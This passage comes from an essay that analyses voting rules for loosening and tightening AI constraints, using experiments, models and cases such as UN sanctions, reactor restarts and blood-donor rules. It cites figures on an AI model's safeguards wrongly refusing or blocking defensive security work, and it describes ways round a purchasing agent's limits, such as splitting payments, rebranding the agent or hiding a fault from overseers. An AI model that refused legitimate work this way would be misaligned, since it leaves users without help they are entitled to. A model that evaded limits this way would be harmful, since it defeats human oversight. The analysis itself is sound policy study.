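| Majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Constructive abstention | 36.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

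Unanimity did badly when warnings were weak, and a simple majority did badly when one warning should have settled the matter. Majority rule with a veto came close to the better of the two in both cases. (Its gap from unanimity in the decisive case, 13.3% against 10.0%, was not statistically significant.)

It worked because the students mostly saved their vetoes for strong evidence. Among those who drew a red ball, about 2% vetoed when warnings were weak and 84% when they were decisive. In the purchasing agent's case, an evaluator whose test came out slightly worse than expected would vote against raising the threshold without vetoing the change, while an auditor holding a forged invoice that the agent had paid would veto it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) give the theory behind this in *Get rid of unanimity rule*, arguing that majority rules with veto power are better for everyone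 than the unanimity rules in common use.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that consensus fails to protect. Under unanimity with weak warnings, students who drew a red ball voted for Blue 53% of the time, whereas theory predicted 77%. They discounted their warnings, but not nearly enough to let many bad changes through. When most of a group's balls were red, the group almost never chose Blue. Nearly all the mistakes were failures to choose Blue when it was correct. In simulations based on the students' votes, a group with five blue balls and four red ones correctly chose Blue only 4% of the time. On this evidence, the practical fault of consensus is that it restricts too much, and vetoes let through fewer bad changes than the theory predicts.

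The wording of the ballot also had a large effect. When the veto was labelled "red", 28% of students with a weak warning used it, and the error rate was about as high as under unanimity. A consent form that gives an AI agent's overseers only "approve" and "reject", with one rejection blocking the change, could similarly turn mild doubts into vetoes. Bouton and colleagues doubt that relabelling alone would affect experienced voters such as members of the UN Security Council.

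The experiment can show how well a rule combines scattered evidence when everyone wants the right answer. Students earned 100 tokens each if their group was right and 10 if it was wrong, and took home about €13 on average. They knew how reliable the balls were and learned the truth after every round. Overseers of an AI system usually don't know how accurate their tests are, may never learn whether a restriction was needed, and may have money or power at stake. States and companies might use a veto often, even on weak evidence, if they benefited from doing so.

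The students also couldn't talk to each other, but overseers usually can. Goeree and Yariv, whose experiment Bouton and colleagues cite, found that communication before the vote greatly reduced the difference between voting rules. If the parties want the same thing, they can report their results honestly and pool them. But they may stop reporting honestly when they differ enough over how bad each error is, a result that the same researchers credit to Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, among others. An auditor that mainly fears missing a needed limit has a reason to exaggerate its warning, while a developer that mainly fears an unnecessary limit has a reason to understate its own.

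### Charging for consent

Suppose the auditor also supplies the people who approve the agent's purchases, and earns $60,000 a year doing so. The developer shows that the limit is no longer needed and that lifting it would save the company $100,000 a year, including the auditor's fee. Everyone else agrees. The auditor can refuse, or it can consent in exchange for a payment of between $60,000 and $100,000 a year, which economists call hold-out.

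If the company pays, the needless limit is at least lifted, and the main effect is that money changes hands. Several parties charging at once do more damage. Suppose lifting the limit harms nobody, and the company's saving is equally likely to be any amount from zero to *V* = $100,000. Each veto holder sets its price separately, without knowing the saving. If the prices add up to *S*, the company pays when its saving is at least *S*, which happens with probability 1 − *S*/*V*. A veto holder that raises its price earns more from each deal but makes a deal less likely. With *n* veto holders, each one's best price is *V*/(*n* + 1).

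| Parties charging | Price each | Total price | Chance the limit is lifted | Veto holders' expected income, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Two | $33,333 | $66,667 | 33% | $22,222 |
| Four | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% | $16,000 |

When four parties set their prices separately, the limit stays in place 80% of the time, and together they earn less than one party would alone. This happens because each ignores how its own price makes the others less likely to be paid. It is a tragedy of the anticommons, an idea associated with the legal scholar Michael Heller, in which something is used too little because too many people can block its use. The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon analysed it with a pricing model of this kind.

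Unlike an ordinary veto, the ratchet rule creates the danger that a party will impose a restriction in order to sell its removal. The company's bank could bar the agent from paying foreign suppliers on Monday, then offer to lift the bar on Tuesday if the company moved its payroll account. The bank could try this alone under the intersection rule, whereas it would need two allies under majority rule. The bar would last only as long as the bank was willing to keep defending it in its own name. A similar threat appeared with chips that stop working unless every approver signs an update.

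Banning payments for consent would stop parties from selling it openly, but a party that profits from a limit could still refuse to loosen it and claim to be cautious, which outsiders could not tell apart from honest doubt. A ban could also block useful bargains, such as an evaluator agreeing to a higher threshold only once the developer has installed better monitoring, which makes the agent safer. It might be more workable to deny a veto to any party that earns money from the constraint, although the people who know most about an AI constraint are often paid to operate it.

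### Restrictions nobody wants to propose

A party that expects a restriction to outlast its purpose may decide not to add it. In the five-party model, each party approved a warranted removal with probability 0.9, and removal took an average of 1.7 monthly reviews. If that probability is 0.6 instead, all five approve 7.8% of the time, and removal takes an average of about 13 reviews.

Suppose the auditor suspects a new fault that would cost the company $40,000 before the developer could fix it. A temporary limit would prevent the loss but cost $5,000 per month in staff time. If the limit lasts 1.7 months, it costs about $8,500, so it is worth adding if the chance of a fault is above 21%. If it lasts nearly 13 months, it costs about $64,000, and an auditor trying to minimize the company's total losses would not add it even if the fault were certain to exist.

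This assumes that each party decides afresh every month. If each instead had a 60% chance of being willing to lift the limit and never changed its mind, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would always refuse.

So a rule designed to make tightening easy can discourage it, and the fear of getting stuck can affect more than one limit. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study bargaining in which circumstances keep changing and each agreement stays in force until the parties replace it. They find that the parties disagree more often than they would if today's decision didn't become tomorrow's starting point. Under certain conditions, even parties with very similar preferences can never agree if they care enough about the future.

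An example with two parties shows how. Suppose the developer and the evaluator must both consent to any change, up or down.

- In bad months, when forged invoices are circulating, both prefer a $200 threshold to a $1,000 one.
- In good months, both prefer $1,000.
- In ordinary months, the developer prefers $1,000 and the evaluator prefers $200.

Each party values having its preferred threshold at $2,000 a month. Three months in five are ordinary, one is good, and one is bad.

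If a bad month comes while the threshold is $1,000, cutting the threshold would gain the developer $2,000 at once. But the lower threshold would then last through an average of 1.5 ordinary months before the next good or bad month, costing the developer $3,000. The developer therefore refuses the cut, even though it would prefer a lower threshold that month. For the same reason, the evaluator refuses to raise a $200 threshold in a good month. Once each expects the other to refuse, both expect any change to be permanent, which gives them an even stronger reason to refuse. The threshold then never changes, although the two parties agree about it 40% of the time.

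The result holds even when the developer and evaluator almost always agree. If only one month in twenty were ordinary, a permanent cut would still cost the developer an average of $100 a month, because the gains in bad months and the losses in good months would cancel out. A developer patient enough to look well beyond 20 months would refuse the cut, provided it expected the evaluator never to agree to a reversal.

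In an earlier draft of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) explain that each party's bias depends on what it wants when the two disagree, regardless of what it wants on average. Two parties that both usually favour a high threshold can still deadlock over a low one. They also argue that a rule that makes change easier in one direction can backfire. Their example is the United States Congress, where budget provisions that increase the deficit need 60% of the votes and those that reduce it or leave it unchanged need a simple majority. Legislators who fear that they could never undo a cut may resist it harder, so the rule could hinder the deficit reduction it was meant to encourage. Dziuda and Loeper derive this prediction from a model and don't test it on budget records.

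The ratchet rule is lopsided in the same way, but it differs from the two-party example because the evaluator can cut the threshold alone. The evaluator therefore has little to lose by agreeing to raise the threshold in a good month, since it can cut it again the next day if conditions change. This removes the fear of loosening, one of the two fears that cause the deadlock. The fear of tightening remains for any party that wants a temporary restriction but expects another party to block lifting it. For example, a developer that finds a fault in its own agent may fix it quietly without imposing a temporary limit, or without telling the evaluator, which could impose one. Under a treaty that needs consensus in both directions, such as the US–China draft, the parties would have both fears.

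Sharing control can also discourage trials. Suppose the five parties could suspend the approval limit for three months, at a cost to each of $2,000 in extra monitoring. Each has an independent 70% chance of liking the change, and would then gain $10,000 if it became permanent. Any party that disliked the change would restore the limit, so the chance of it becoming permanent is only about 17%. Each party's expected gain is therefore about $1,700, which is less than the trial would cost it.

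- A party that controlled the later decision alone would expect 0.7 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $5,000 from the trial.
- Under the ratchet rule, the change lasts only if all five like it, so each party expects 0.7⁵ × $10,000 − $2,000, which is a loss of about $320.

Any of the five would run the trial if it were in charge, but none will consent to it under the current rule. The economist Bruno Strulovici reached a similar conclusion in a general theory of collective experimentation. He found that a group voting on whether to continue an experiment will experiment less than any member would if that member made all future decisions alone. This is a problem for AI constraints because a trial is often the best way to find out whether a constraint is still needed.

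### Leaving the agreement or working around it

Parties that can't get a constraint lifted may try to get around it. The simplest way is to split the activity. If the purchasing agent needs approval above $1,000, the developer can have it pay a $1,500 bill in two instalments of $750. A laboratory facing a cap on the size of training runs might try to pass off one long run as several short ones.

The developer could also get around the limits by releasing the same agent as a new product and claiming that the old limits never applied to it, or by calling an exemption a "pilot". Or it could hire another company's agent to do the buying. It could do any of this without asking the other parties to loosen a limit, so they would have no chance to use their vetoes.

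The ratchet rule is good at closing gaps of this kind within the agreement. Extending the limit to "all payments to one supplier within 30 days" is a tightening, so the auditor could do it alone on the day it noticed the split payments. Under majority rule the auditor would need allies, and if tightening required consensus, the developer could block the change to protect its own loophole. But these repairs accumulate. A repair aimed at split invoices would also apply to a supplier that delivers bread every morning, and the company might need years of consent votes to remove rules against tricks that nobody uses any more.

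Fixes to the rule can't constrain a party that has left. A company bound only by its own policy can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and a member of a joint scheme can usually resign. Suppose a developer could move its agent to a subsidiary outside the scheme for $100,000. It would stay if it faced one needless limit that cost $5,000 a month for 13 months, but two such limits would cost $130,000, so it would leave. It would then be free of the needed limits as well.

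The usual response is to make leaving expensive. If customers, insurers and banks refused to deal with an agent outside the scheme, so that moving it cost the developer $500,000, the developer would accept both limits. The US–China draft would require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. That is stronger than a financial penalty, but it works only if somebody can find the clusters and enforce the surrender.

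However, costly exit strengthens hold-out. When the developer could leave for $100,000, the other parties couldn't demand more than that in total for their consent without driving it away. Raising the cost to $500,000 lets them demand up to five times as much, if the constraints hurt the developer that badly. A company or state that foresees this may refuse to join, and those with the most advanced AI are likely to have the most to lose from a permanent veto. Designers could make leaving costly and also make it hard to charge for consent, for instance by taking away the veto of any party that profits from a constraint, but someone would need the authority to apply each such safeguard over that party's objection.

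## Have similar rules kept restrictions after the evidence changed?

Several institutions outside AI have kept restrictions for years after the case for them weakened, and in some, one party's refusal was enough to keep them in place. But regulators that could have acted alone have sometimes been just as slow, so a long delay doesn't by itself show that the voting rule caused it. The clearest evidence against requiring consensus comes from the United Nations list of people linked to Al-Qaida. In 2008, when any one country could block a removal, three of ten requests succeeded. About two thirds have succeeded under a later system, in which an independent reviewer's advice to remove a name normally takes effect unless every country objects.

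None of these cases uses a rule that lets any party tighten restrictions but requires consensus to loosen them. The return of UN sanctions on Iran comes closest, because one country could start it alone.

| Case | Who could tighten | Who had to agree to loosen | How long loosening took | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN embargo on Iraq | Nine of 15 Security Council members, with no veto | The same | Almost 13 years | Consensus both ways |
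| Al-Qaida list before 2011 | All 15 committee members | All 15 | Often years | Consensus both ways |
| Al-Qaida list since 2011 | All 15 committee members | The Ombudsperson, unless all 15 object | 60 days from the recommendation | Consensus to keep |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Any one participant in the 2015 deal | Nine Council members, with no veto | Validity disputed since 2025 | Ratchet rule |
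| US classified records | One agency | Every agency with information in the document | Often more than 25 years | Intersection rule |
| Japan's reactors | The regulator or a court, and local leaders in practice | Whoever had refused | Four to 15 years | Intersection rule |
| US blood-donor rules | The Food and Drug Administration | The same | 30 years to the first change | One party both ways |
| State tax limits | A majority, by cutting taxes | Three fifths to three quarters | Varies | Supermajority one way |

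### The veto on ending sanctions

A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 members' votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq by 13 votes to none. The ban had no end date, so ending it required a second decision, which any permanent member could veto.

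The law professor David Caron analysed this problem in a 1993 article, *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. He pointed out that a permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from ending an existing measure, as well as to block a new one, and called this the reverse veto. He proposed writing a different voting rule into the original resolution, so that a stated majority could later end the measure over a permanent member's objection. If the resolution had instead included an end date, any permanent member could have ended the measure by vetoing its renewal.

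The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 would end part of the embargo, letting Iraq sell oil freely again, once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. But President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he didn't want to lift the sanctions while Saddam Hussein was in power. Madeleine Albright, then Secretary of State, said in 1997 that the United States disagreed with countries that would lift them if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

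In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Outsiders couldn't have known this at the time. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, and in 1995 it admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended, so the embargo may have helped stop him from doing so.

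The evidence on the embargo's harm was unreliable too. A 1999 survey suggested that about 500,000 more young children had died than if earlier trends had continued, and campaigners used the figure to argue for lifting the sanctions. Later surveys found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the data. The government had an interest in exaggerating the harm, much as a developer might exaggerate how much an approval limit hurts it.

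It is also hard to show that the veto kept the embargo in place. Neither the United States nor Britain ever had to veto a resolution to lift it. In December 1999, 11 of the 15 members voted to keep the sanctions while offering to suspend them if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors. The other four, including France, Russia and China, abstained, so there was support for a softer policy, but nothing shows that nine members would have voted to end the embargo outright. Members may not have proposed ending it because they expected a veto, and the voting record would not show that.

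A sanctions committee approved many of Iraq's purchases by consensus, so any member could stop a shipment. By early 2002, members, mainly the United States, were blocking contracts worth about $5 billion. Some of the equipment could have had military uses. In May 2002 the UN Security Council made approval nearly automatic for goods not on a list of sensitive items, reserving close scrutiny for the purchases that seemed most dangerous.

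The Council lifted the trade embargo on 22 May 2003, two months after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. Fourteen members voted in favour and Syria didn't take part. The Survey Group had not yet reported, so the question about weapons was still unsettled. The evidence hadn't changed, but the countries most opposed to lifting the sanctions were now running Iraq and wanted it to trade.

One country could keep the embargo in force, as one party could under a ratchet rule, but no country could have imposed it alone. The embargo also had a different purpose from AI constraints. Sanctions put pressure on a government to change its behaviour, so lifting them is a concession as well as a judgement about safety. An approval limit on a purchasing agent isn't meant to punish the agent.

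### Getting off the Al-Qaida list

All 15 members of the UN Security Council sit on the committee that keeps the Al-Qaida list. States must freeze the assets of everyone on the list and stop them from travelling. A government proposes a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects. Before 2011, removing a name normally needed consensus too, but adding one was easier in practice. A member could let a listing through by staying silent, and it probably had little reason to dispute another government's suspect. Once a name was on the list, one member that still suspected the person was enough to keep it there.

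The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. In September 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure that froze his assets, because he had never had a fair chance to answer the case against him. The ruling concerned his rights and didn't establish whether he had financed terrorism. Seven weeks after the ruling, the committee gave the EU a summary of its reasons for listing him. It removed him from the list in October 2012.

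The UN Security Council's 1267 committee added 32 names to its sanctions list in 2008 and removed three, including that of a dead man, according to the Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1267 (1999)* (2008). The committee turned down seven other requests and ended the year with 507 entries on the list.

The Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal. At first the Ombudsperson could only make observations, and the committee still decided by consensus. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, says in testimony published by openparliament.ca that one member could say it disagreed "and that would end it". In June 2011 the Council gave her the power to make recommendations and reversed the voting rule. If she recommended removal, the name would come off the list in 60 days unless every committee member disagreed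 or one member took the case to the Council. Prost said neither had happened by the time she testified.

By 28 March 2025, the committee had granted 72 (69%) of the 105 requests that went through the full process and refused the other 33, according to the UN Security Council's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The successful requests removed 67 people and 28 organisations from the list.

A calculation shows how much the reform shifted the power to decide. Suppose each of the 15 members independently favours a removal with the probability in the first column, and nobody takes the case to the Council.

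| Chance that each member favours removal | Removed if all must agree | Removed unless all object |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 79% |

In the last row, the typical member is strongly against removal, yet the name is still removed 79% of the time. Governments consult each other, so the real figures would be less extreme. But besides taking away a veto, the reform left the decision almost entirely to the Ombudsperson, so its safety depends on that person's judgement. The 33 refusals suggest that the post hasn't become a formality.

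The rise from three in ten to about two in three is large, but the two figures don't cleanly separate the periods before and after the reform. The first covers one year and only ten requests. The second includes any requests decided between the Ombudsperson's arrival in 2010 and the reform in 2011. The Ombudsperson also interviews petitioners, collects evidence from governments and asks whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today, regardless of what the committee knew when it added the name. Better evidence might have led to more removals even under the old voting rule.

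The committee also removed many names before the voting rule changed. According to UN News' *UN panel removes 45 names from Taliban sanctions list*, it removed 45 names in 2010 after reviewing nearly 500, in a review that the Council had ordered and set a deadline for. So some names had stayed on the list because nobody had checked them, and consensus was not a major obstacle once somebody did. Even then, the committee's chairman said it was "not easy to get dead people off the list", because members wanted proof of death and an account of what had happened to the assets.

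A better rule for deciding requests helps only people who make them. The Ombudsperson's office had accepted only 112 requests by March 2025. Low awareness among the people listed may be one reason, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The office has also run short of money, and the UN Security Council reported that the Ombudsperson couldn't interview one petitioner on time because there were no funds for the trip. It also reported that he had resigned with effect from October 2025. Names can also be removed in other ways, such as at the request of the government that proposed them, so later removals, including the seven in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026), may not have resulted from the Ombudsperson's work.

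An overseer can usually retest an AI agent, whereas the Ombudsperson has to judge a person's past from intelligence that governments may refuse to share. The people on the list also have rights of their own, which strengthens the case for putting the burden on those who want to keep the restriction.

### Iran and the power to restore

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto restoring the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The UN Security Council therefore included a procedure known as snapback in Resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

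On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure together, although any one of them could have used it alone. REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues* describes this as coordinated action to reimpose UN sanctions. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also got four. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

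Iran, Russia and China reject that description. They argue that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes, so their notification had no legal effect. They therefore hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the remaining restrictions. The Europeans reply that they followed the steps in the resolution and that Iran's breaches came first.

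The United States had already lost to a similar argument in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. It claimed that it was still a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN didn't restore the sanctions. An AI agreement that lets any party tighten constraints alone would need to settle who counts as a party, including, for instance, whether a developer that had left a joint scheme could still restrict the others.

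The procedure resembles a ratchet because loosening is now much harder than tightening was. Lifting the sanctions again would take nine votes and no veto. But the countries that could restore the sanctions are not the same as those that can veto their removal. Germany could restore them alone but has no veto over their removal, while China has that veto even though it denies that the sanctions are in force.

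The sanctions on Iran aren't a clear case of a restriction outliving its evidence. In June 2025 international inspectors estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, whereas the nuclear deal allowed it to enrich only to 3.67%. Iran had begun to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions, so each side could accuse the other of breaking a promise. The case does expose a weakness in enforcement, because a state that considers the sanctions void can keep trading with Iran. Software that checks an AI agent's permissions doesn't leave each party to decide which restrictions are in force.

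### Documents with several owners

One American official with the right authority can classify a document, but several agencies may have to clear it for release. A State Department cable from 1975 might quote a CIA source and describe a Pentagon plan. Each agency decides whether to release its own information, so the State Department has to refer the cable to the other two. If only the CIA objects, it may be possible to release the cable with the CIA's lines blacked out.

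In December 2009 President Obama said the National Archives held more than 400 million pages that the public still couldn't read because of referrals and problems with earlier reviews. The pages had been subject to automatic declassification, which normally applies after 25 years. He gave the government until the end of 2013 to deal with them, which meant getting through about 100 million pages a year, or 400,000 every working day.

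The queue had other causes besides the number of agencies. Reviewing a page takes staff time, and the benefit goes mostly to historians and other readers outside the agency. Congress had also ordered extra checks for nuclear secrets after agencies released some by mistake. And reviewers still withheld a substantial share of the pages they reviewed, so the size of the backlog isn't a measure of how many pages were safe to release.

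A single agency can take even longer to lift a restriction. The CIA did not release six documents from 1917 and 1918 until 2011, though no other agency's veto caused the delay. Some of the documents described recipes for secret ink. The agency said advances in technology had only recently made the release possible.

The appeals process gives some evidence about the effect of the voting rule itself. When an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who requested it can eventually appeal to an interagency panel, which decides by majority vote. The panel has released more text from most of the documents it has ruled on. It reviews the same documents on largely the same evidence, but an agency that wants secrecy can no longer insist on it alone. People presumably appeal when they expect to win, so the panel's record doesn't show that most refusals are mistaken.

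This is an example of the intersection rule, since each agency can lift its own objection without asking the others. It is also one of the cases where caution is easiest to defend, because nobody can make a published secret confidential again. An AI agent's overseers, by contrast, can usually restore an approval limit that they lifted too soon.

### Japan's idle reactors

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. By May 2012 none was running. Two ran again for about a year, but from September 2013 to August 2015 the country had no nuclear power at all. Several bodies could stop a reactor from restarting:

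- The operator, which has to apply and pay for the safety work.
- The Nuclear Regulation Authority, a regulator created in 2012, which checks the reactor against safety standards that took effect in July 2013.
- The governor of the prefecture and the leaders of the host town, whose consent operators seek by custom, although no law gives them a veto.
- The courts, which can order a reactor to stop even after everyone else has agreed.

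| By | Reactors restarted under the new standards |
|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 0 |
| End of 2015 | 2 |
| End of 2018 | 9 |
| End of 2021 | 10 |
| End of 2024 | 14 |
| Early 2026 | 15 |

These totals are cumulative, and some of the reactors stopped again for a time. A court halted Takahama 3 in March 2016, less than two months after it restarted, and a higher court let it resume a year later.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, gives the best-known estimate of deaths caused by the shutdown. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and then how many more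 died in very cold weather. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices, in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,500. They estimated that the accident itself caused about 1,200 deaths, mainly from the evacuation.

The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that happened after 2011. The government was urging people to save electricity, the yen fell, and the earthquake had disrupted some regions more than others. Many Japanese homes also burn kerosene for heat, so electricity prices may be a poor guide to how cold people were. The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse. It also can't measure the damage a second accident would have done, which was the risk the shutdown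 was meant to reduce.

Those deaths also don't count against the local vetoes, because for nearly all of the period the economists studied, the reactors would have stayed shut even if every governor had wanted them open. The new safety standards didn't exist until July 2013, and no reactor passed them until September 2014, when the regulator cleared the first unit at Sendai. The governor there consented two months later.

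Later figures also suggest that local refusal explains only a minority of the idle reactors. Operators have retired 21 of the original 54, and 15 of the remaining 33 had restarted by early 2026. Of the 18 still idle, 15 had no approval from the regulator. It had rejected one, Tsuruga 2, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor building. For the others, it was still reviewing the application or the operator had never applied. The remaining three had approval but were waiting for something else, such as construction work or local consent. Local opposition may still have mattered more than these figures suggest, since an operator has little reason to apply if it expects a governor to refuse.

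Several separate causes delayed the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a reactor on the west coast. The regulator approved its design in December 2017, but in 2021 it barred the plant from operating after finding serious lapses in security. It lifted that order in December 2023. The governor consented in November 2025, and the reactor restarted in January 2026. Local consent accounts for at most about two of the eight years between design approval and restart, and the security order accounts for more than two and a half.

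This is also an intersection rule, because each body could withdraw its own objection. The comparison with an AI agent is weakest on cost and speed. An operator may spend years and billions of dollars on sea walls and backup power before it can restart a reactor, whereas a developer can change an agent's spending threshold in minutes. With software, a delay of several years would more likely come from the overseers.

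### Slow change under one regulator

American rules on blood donation changed slowly even though nobody could veto the regulator's decisions. In September 1985 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood centres to turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977, even once. Thousands of people had caught HIV from transfusions and blood products, and the first blood test, introduced that March, could miss an infection for weeks.

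By about 2000, newer tests had cut that gap to roughly ten days. The limits of the test then made a poor case for a lifetime ban, because a man infected years earlier would almost certainly test positive. In 2006 the American Red Cross and two other blood-banking organisations called the ban medically and scientifically unwarranted. The FDA first loosened it in December 2015, about 15 years after the better tests, by reducing it to 12 months. It reduced the ban again to three months in April 2020. In May 2023 it dropped the special rule and recommended asking every donor the same questions about recent sexual behaviour.

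The FDA could have acted sooner without any other party's agreement, so a consensus requirement can't explain the delay. But its advisers were divided. One committee voted 7 to 6 against relaxing the ban in 2000, and another voted 9 to 6 against a change in 2010, while agreeing that the existing policy was less than ideal. Some members wanted more data on which men could safely donate. The memory of the 1980s also made mistakes politically dangerous. Officials who loosened the rule might be blamed if even one patient was infected, but they wouldn't be blamed for donations lost by keeping it.

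The change in 2020 shows that regulators could loosen the restriction quickly when its harm became obvious. The pandemic had forced blood centres to cancel thousands of donation drives, which increased the need for blood, and the FDA shortened the ban within weeks even though the evidence about HIV had barely changed in that time.

The restriction applied to a group of people, many of whom posed no risk, so it raised questions of discrimination that a limit on software doesn't. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how long a cautious body can take to loosen a rule even when it doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

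### Habit and the cost of change

Constitutional provisions also tend to survive chances to rewrite them. When a country replaces its constitution, the new one matches the old by 81% on average, according to figures from Zachary Elkins and colleagues cited in Varol's *Constitutional Stickiness* (2016). After an amendment the match is 97%, which isn't surprising, since most amendments concern only a few clauses. The 81% figure is stronger evidence that provisions persist, because the drafters of a new constitution could in principle start from a blank page. Varol argues that provisions often survive even where amendment is easy, and that American scholars therefore blame their own constitution's high threshold too much.

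Some of his explanations are rational. Drafting, negotiating and carrying out a change all take time and effort, and a provision that works well enough may not be worth replacing. Others are psychological. Besides status quo bias, he lists anchoring (people start from an existing figure and adjust it too little) and the availability heuristic (they judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example). People also get used to arrangements they once disliked, and may revere a constitution too much to criticise it.

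These could affect an AI constraint. Overseers negotiating over a $200 threshold might settle on $300 even when the evidence supported $1,000. A vivid story about a forged invoice might influence them more than 10,000 genuine ones. Staff who had spent a year approving every small purchase might stop noticing how much time it took.

People also tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that would itself kill some children. Many refused it even when it would kill fewer children than the disease. Lifting a constraint is an action and keeping it usually isn't, so the same bias would make overseers keep restrictions that do more harm than they prevent. The reversal test can expose some of this bias, but it can't show whether a group would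 have acted differently under another voting rule.

### How much of the delay comes from the vote?

State taxes offer a more direct test of the voting rule. About a dozen American states require a legislative supermajority, from three fifths to three quarters, to raise taxes, but only a simple majority to cut them. In *Supermajority Voting Requirements for Tax Increases* (2000), the economist Brian Knight asked whether this rule lowers taxes. Comparing states with and without the rule could overstate or understate its effect. Voters who dislike taxes may be more likely to adopt the rule, and they would elect legislators who kept taxes low anyway. Or voters may adopt it because their legislators keep raising taxes.

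Knight dealt with this by comparing each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states. He also used differences in how easily states can amend their constitutions, because an easier process makes a state more likely to adopt the requirement regardless of its attitude toward taxes. He concluded that the requirement significantly lowered taxes.

A lopsided voting rule can have an effect beyond the preferences of the people who adopt it. However, a state whose constitution is easy to amend may also adopt other limits on taxes, which could account for part of the effect found by the second method. The study also doesn't establish whether the lower taxes were better. The easier direction still required a majority, whereas a ratchet rule lets a single party tighten constraints, so the ratchet rule's effect could be larger or simply different.

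A long delay is poor evidence about the voting rule because slow parties and demanding rules can produce the same result. Suppose new evidence shows that a constraint is needless. Each of five parties takes an average of *m* years to accept it, with the same chance of being persuaded in any month, independently of the others, and never goes back. The average wait is then:

- One party decides alone: *m*
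- Three of the five must agree: *m*(1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 0.78*m*
- All five must agree: *m*(1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2.28*m*

If each of five parties takes six years on average to accept the evidence, a single decision-maker lifts the constraint after six years, a majority after 4.7 and all five after 13.7. But a more cautious single decision-maker, who took 13.7 years to accept the evidence, would be just as slow as the five together. To attribute a delay to the consensus rule, we therefore need to know when each party was ready to loosen the constraint. The delay due to consensus, compared with majority rule, is the time between a majority being willing to loosen and the last party agreeing.

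By that measure, we can't calculate a figure for the Iraq embargo, because no vote shows whether or when nine members became willing to end it. The figure for the blood-donor rule is zero, because only the FDA had to agree. Prost's account makes it likely that single members were keeping names on the Al-Qaida list against the wishes of others, but the committee doesn't publish who objected.

Caution also delays the lifting of a constraint more when the decision requires consensus. If omission bias doubled the time each party took to accept the evidence, from six years to 12, a majority would lift the constraint 4.7 years later, a single decision-maker six years later, and a group that needed consensus 13.7 years later.

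## Does a lone power to restrict prevent harm?

One party's power to stop an activity can prevent harm, but there is little good evidence of how often it does. Workers with the authority to stop a dangerous job sometimes hesitate to use it. In 1986 the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets withdrew an objection to launching Challenger that could have saved the crew. A restriction can also cause harm by blocking a repair or keeping security defenders from using a tool. In one test in 2026, an AI model refused about 5% of attempts at defensive security work, and in another its safeguards blocked 68%.

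### Counting accidents that didn't happen

A prevented accident usually leaves no record. If the auditor freezes the purchasing agent's payment to a new supplier, the company may never learn whether it would have lost the money. The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 is similarly hard to judge because nobody knows what users would have done with the model in that time.

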